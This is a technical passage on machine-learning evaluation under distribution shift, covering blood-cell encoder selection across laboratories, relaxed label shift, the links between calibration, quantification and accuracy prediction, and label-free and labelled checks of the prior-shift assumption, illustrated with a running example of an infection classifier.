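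On held-out images from the original collection, all the encoders scored between 0.98 and 0.997. On the other collections, their scores fell by 34% to 72%. DinoBloom-L, an encoder built for blood cells, had the best validation score but came tenth on MLL23, a collection from a Munich laboratory. It scored 0.552 there, while the best encoder, RedDino, scored 0.704. With equal numbers of each cell type in the test data, choosing by validation score gave a regret of 0 on one collection, 0.064 on another and 0.151 on MLL23. When Sharma and Tapadiva used each of the four collections as the original in turn, the encoder with the best validation score was no longer the best in 8 of the 12 pairings.

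The most promising method they found for choosing an encoder from unlabelled images averages each classifier's predicted probabilities over the batch and picks the encoder whose average is spread most evenly over the five types. This would avoid encoders that fail on a new scanner, because they tend to put too many cells into one type. On MLL23, for example, a smaller version of DinoBloom-L labelled 57% of lymphocytes as neutrophils.

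With balanced classes, the method seemed almost perfect. Sharma and Tapadiva then resampled the MLL23 images to more realistic mixes.

| Class mix in the MLL23 test data | Neutrophils | Regret, most even predictions | Regret, best validation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 20% | 0.002 | 0.162 |
| Like normal blood | 62% | 0.290 | 0.151 |
| Mostly neutrophils | 80% | 0.372 | 0.139 |
| Few lymphocytes | 40% | 0.252 | 0.122 |

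In normal blood, a good classifier should find many neutrophils and very few basophils, so its predictions are uneven. The method rejects this classifier in favour of one that assigns cells too evenly across the types. Batches of 8 to 400 images all gave high regret, so small samples were not the cause.

All four rows use images from the same collection, so the differences between them come from the class mix. Choosing by validation score gives a regret between 0.12 and 0.16 in every row, so most of that regret comes from the change of laboratory. The label-free method's regret comes almost entirely from the class mix. No row combines a new class mix with the original scanner, so the table doesn't show how the validation winner would perform under prior probability shift alone.

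Sharma and Tapadiva also tried correcting the predictions with black-box shift estimation, which extends the adjusted count to several classes. The correction lowered the average macro-F1 in all 18 combinations of the three new collections and six class mixes, by 0.035 on average. The method relies on the confusion matrix from the original scanner, which is no longer accurate for a new scanner.

Some of the loss could come from the measure, because macro-F1 gives rare cell types as much weight as common ones, and the correction favours common types. But the main cause seems to be the scanner. Adjusting the encoder outputs to the new scanner raised macro-F1 by 0.059 on average, and adding black-box shift estimation afterwards reduced that gain only slightly, to 0.055.

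That first adjustment also has to account for class mix. A new scanner shifts the average value of each number the encoder produces, and a simple fix is to subtract the new batch's average. If 80% of the batch are neutrophils, however, that average is close to a typical neutrophil's, and subtracting it removes information about the cell type. This fix reduced macro-F1 in 6 of the 18 combinations. Sharma and Tapadiva instead averaged within each predicted cell type and then took the mean of those averages, so that every type counted equally. This raised the average score in all 18 combinations, though it harmed some individual encoders.

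The study covers five cell types and four collections. DinoBloom's developers had trained it on images from every collection except the original one, so Sharma and Tapadiva could not separate the effect of that training from the effect of the scanner. They found no label-free method they could recommend for choosing an encoder, and they suggest validating on data from several representative laboratories.

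### Moderate changes within each class

Garg and colleagues studied a similar mixture of changes on a much larger scale in 2023. In what they call relaxed label shift, the class prevalences may change by any amount, but the features within each class may change only by a limited amount. They made 560 pairs of training and deployment data, such as photographs and sketches of the same objects, from 14 datasets of images, text and tables. They trained more than 30,000 models to compare 13 methods of domain adaptation, which use unlabelled deployment data to adapt a classifier.

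Most of the methods beat an unadapted classifier when class prevalences stayed roughly the same, but did worse than it when prevalences changed a lot. Garg and colleagues then balanced the classes during training, using predicted labels for the deployment data, and afterwards adjusted the predictions to the estimated deployment prevalences. Together, these corrections often improved accuracy by 2 to 10 points under large changes in prevalence, and made little difference when prevalences had not changed.

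The methods used to estimate prevalence assume prior probability shift, so their estimates weren't guaranteed to be right. The estimates were still good enough to help, perhaps because the classes had changed only moderately. On image and tabular data, they were also better when they came from an adapted classifier. The blood-cell results fit this pattern, since black-box shift estimation did much less harm after the adjustment for the scanner. Correcting for prevalence seems safer after the team has dealt with as much of the other change as it can.

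Many earlier researchers had tuned their hyperparameters on labelled deployment data, which a real team would not have. In their benchmark, Garg and colleagues chose the learning rate and regularisation strength by the unadapted classifier's accuracy on held-out data from the original source, and kept those values for every method. They also used this held-out data to decide when to stop training. For settings specific to one method, they followed the original papers.

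For comparison, they also stopped training at the point with the best deployment accuracy, which requires deployment labels. The choice of stopping rule changed accuracy by about 2 points on images and 8 on tables. On text, the difference was about 2 points without the corrections for class shares and negligible with them, which suggests that prevalence was the main reason for the wrong stopping point there. These differences include some luck, as the gap to any oracle does. They also cover only the choice between stages of one training run, so they give little indication of how much accuracy is lost when choosing between different models.

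### The best method depends on the kind of shift

*On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* compares methods from all three fields under covariate shift and under prior probability shift. In it, Alejandro Moreo first proves that, for two classes, a perfect solution to any one of the problems would also solve the other two. Suppose a perfect accuracy predictor gives A an accuracy of about 97% on the 31% of patients A flags and about 71% on the 69% A clears. The infected then make up 97% of the first group and 29% of the second, or 50% of all patients.

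Because of this equivalence, a prevalence estimate, a corrected probability and a predicted accuracy that all rest on the same assumption can agree with each other and all be wrong. Their agreement therefore doesn't give a team an independent check.

For prior probability shift, Moreo drew samples of 250 cases from ten tabular datasets, with prevalences picked at random. For covariate shift, he trained language models on one collection of reviews, such as film reviews, and tested them on mixtures of that collection and another, such as reviews of businesses. The table gives each accuracy predictor's average rank among 14 methods for covariate shift and 11 for prior probability shift. Lower is better.

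| Method | Covariate shift | Prior probability shift |
|---|---|---|
| Validation accuracy, unadjusted | 6.18 | 7.15 |
| Average thresholded confidence | 5.03 | 5.65 |
| Difference of confidences | 4.70 | 4.17 |
| LEAP | 6.13 | 4.05 |

LEAP was the best method under prior probability shift but no better than the unadjusted validation accuracy under covariate shift. For one model trained on business reviews and tested on film reviews, LEAP's accuracy estimate was off by 9.9 points on average, the validation accuracy by 11.3, and average thresholded confidence by 2.6.

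The ranking of prevalence estimation methods nearly reversed between the two kinds of shift. Under covariate shift, the probability of a class given the features stays the same, so averaging a calibrated classifier's probabilities gives a good estimate. Correcting with the old TPR and FPR adds error, and plain counting beat the adjusted methods. Under prior probability shift, the adjusted methods were clearly best. TransCal, a calibration method designed for covariate shift, gave the best prevalence estimates under covariate shift and the worst of 13 under prior probability shift.

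Difference of confidences did well under both kinds of shift, but it had an advantage because Moreo matched its shifted validation samples to the kind he was testing. A team using the method would have to know which kind to expect. Moreo also tested the two shifts separately, used only two-class problems, and measured how accurate the predictions were but not whether they would lead to the right choice of model.

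### Checking the assumption without labels

Under prior probability shift, anything calculated from a patient's features, including a classifier's score, keeps the same distribution within each class. The scores in a new batch should therefore be a mixture of the infected and uninfected score distributions from the validation set. Quantifiers that match distributions already search for the closest mixture. If even that mixture fits badly, the assumption of prior probability shift is wrong.

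The cases below use the scoring function with three scores and the outbreak in which A's TPR has fallen to 0.40. In the first, the infected patients who no longer get the top score get the middle one instead, because their symptoms are milder. In the second, about a third of infected patients have no symptoms and look exactly like uninfected people.

| Share of the batch with each score | 0.77 | 0.29 | 0.01 |
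|---|---|---|---|
| Milder symptoms: observed | 21% | 29% | 50% |
| Milder symptoms: closest mixture, 46% infected | 29% | 18% | 53% |
| A third without symptoms: observed | 21% | 15% | 64% |
| A third without symptoms: closest mixture, 33% infected | 21% | 15% | 64% |

The first batch has too many middling scores to fit any mixture of the validation distributions for infected and uninfected patients. If those distributions are known exactly, a chi-squared test on 100 patients would detect this about four times in five. The second batch fits a mixture perfectly, but at the wrong prevalence. No test on unlabelled data can detect the change, even with every feature and an unlimited number of patients, because the data have the same distribution as a batch with 33% infected and ordinary symptoms.

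If the products output only yes or no, a team can compare the prevalence estimates from different classifiers. With 30% infected, A's labels give an estimate of 20%. If B's rates haven't changed, its labels give 30%, and the disagreement shows that something is wrong. But classifiers trained on the same features are likely to fail together. If B's TPR has also fallen by 0.20, its estimate is 22.5%, too close to A's for the team to notice the difference in a small batch.

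Prior-shift detectors look for a change in prevalence and assume, without testing, that the distribution of scores within each class stays the same. *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* describes one that updates its evidence with each new patient. To detect a rise from 10% to 50% infected, it multiplies a running total by 4.0 for a patient who scores 0.77, by 1.8 for a score of 0.29 and by 0.6 for a score of 0.01. Each multiplier is how common that score is after the change divided by how common it was before. The detector resets the total to 1 if it falls below 1, and raises an alarm when the total passes a limit set in advance. If the new prevalence is unknown, the method averages over a range of possible values.

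In simulations, the detector also performed well when the assumption was mildly wrong. It is therefore useful as a general alarm, but it does not identify the cause. For example, a faulty thermometer that reads too high could raise the scores and look like an outbreak. If a team then corrected for a higher prevalence, it would flag even more healthy patients.

A detector can also miss a real change. When a third of infected patients have no symptoms, evidence for an outbreak at 50% prevalence builds up about five times as slowly. If the share infected rises only from 10% to 15% when the symptoms change, the two effects cancel. The scores then have the same distribution as in validation, so no detector that relies on them will detect the change.

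### Labelling a small deployment sample

Labels from deployment can reveal changes that don't show up in unlabelled data, but it matters which patients the team labels. Hospitals often confirm only the cases that a classifier flags. In the outbreak where A's TPR has fallen to 0.40, 95% of the patients it flags are infected. If the TPR had held and the prevalence were 33%, as the adjusted count suggests, the figure would be 94%. Checking only the flagged patients would therefore wrongly reassure the team that the TPR had held.

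The team can detect the change by testing a random sample of the patients whom A passes. If the old rates still held at 33% prevalence, about 17% of these patients would be infected, but the real figure is 38%. In a sample of 30, the team would find about 11 infections instead of the expected 5. The check works even when a third of infected patients have no symptoms, provided that the label comes from a laboratory test and not from the same symptoms.

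To measure the TPR directly, the team needs about 50 infected patients for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 0.60 to 0.40. If 10% of patients are infected, that means labelling about 500 at random. The team can also check where each new infected patient's score falls in a ranking of the infected validation patients' scores. If the class has not changed, every position is equally likely. Smirnov and Schlembach build a quantifier on this property in a paper collected by Bunse, González and colleagues (2025) in *Proceedings of the 5th International Workshop on Learning to Quantify*. If most of the new scores fall near the bottom of the ranking, the class has changed, even if few patients have crossed the threshold.

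The team can also compare the candidates on the labelled sample without making the assumption. In the outbreak where B's rates have held, B's accuracy is 90% and A's is 69%. If the sample has 100 patients and B flags everyone A flags, the 21-point difference has a standard error of about 5 points, so the team would almost certainly choose B. With a sample of that size, the team could not tell which of two candidates was better if their accuracies differed by 2 points.

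Recalibrating a classifier can take fewer labels than choosing one. With 32 labelled images from a new scanner, Sharma and Tapadiva reduced the average calibration error from 0.351 to 0.088, close to the 0.074 they reached with all the labels. They fitted only one number, the temperature, for each encoder. Comparing the encoders on macro-F1 would take many more images, because 32 cells from normal blood contain, on average, only one eosinophil or basophil in total.

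A labelled sample represents only the patients and the period it came from. A sample from one ward may miss a change in another, and a sample taken before a new variant arrives does not measure the TPR afterwards. The labels must also mean the same thing as in validation. If the hospital has switched to a more sensitive laboratory test, newly detected mild cases will count as infections, and A's TPR will appear to fall even though neither the patients nor the classifier has changed.
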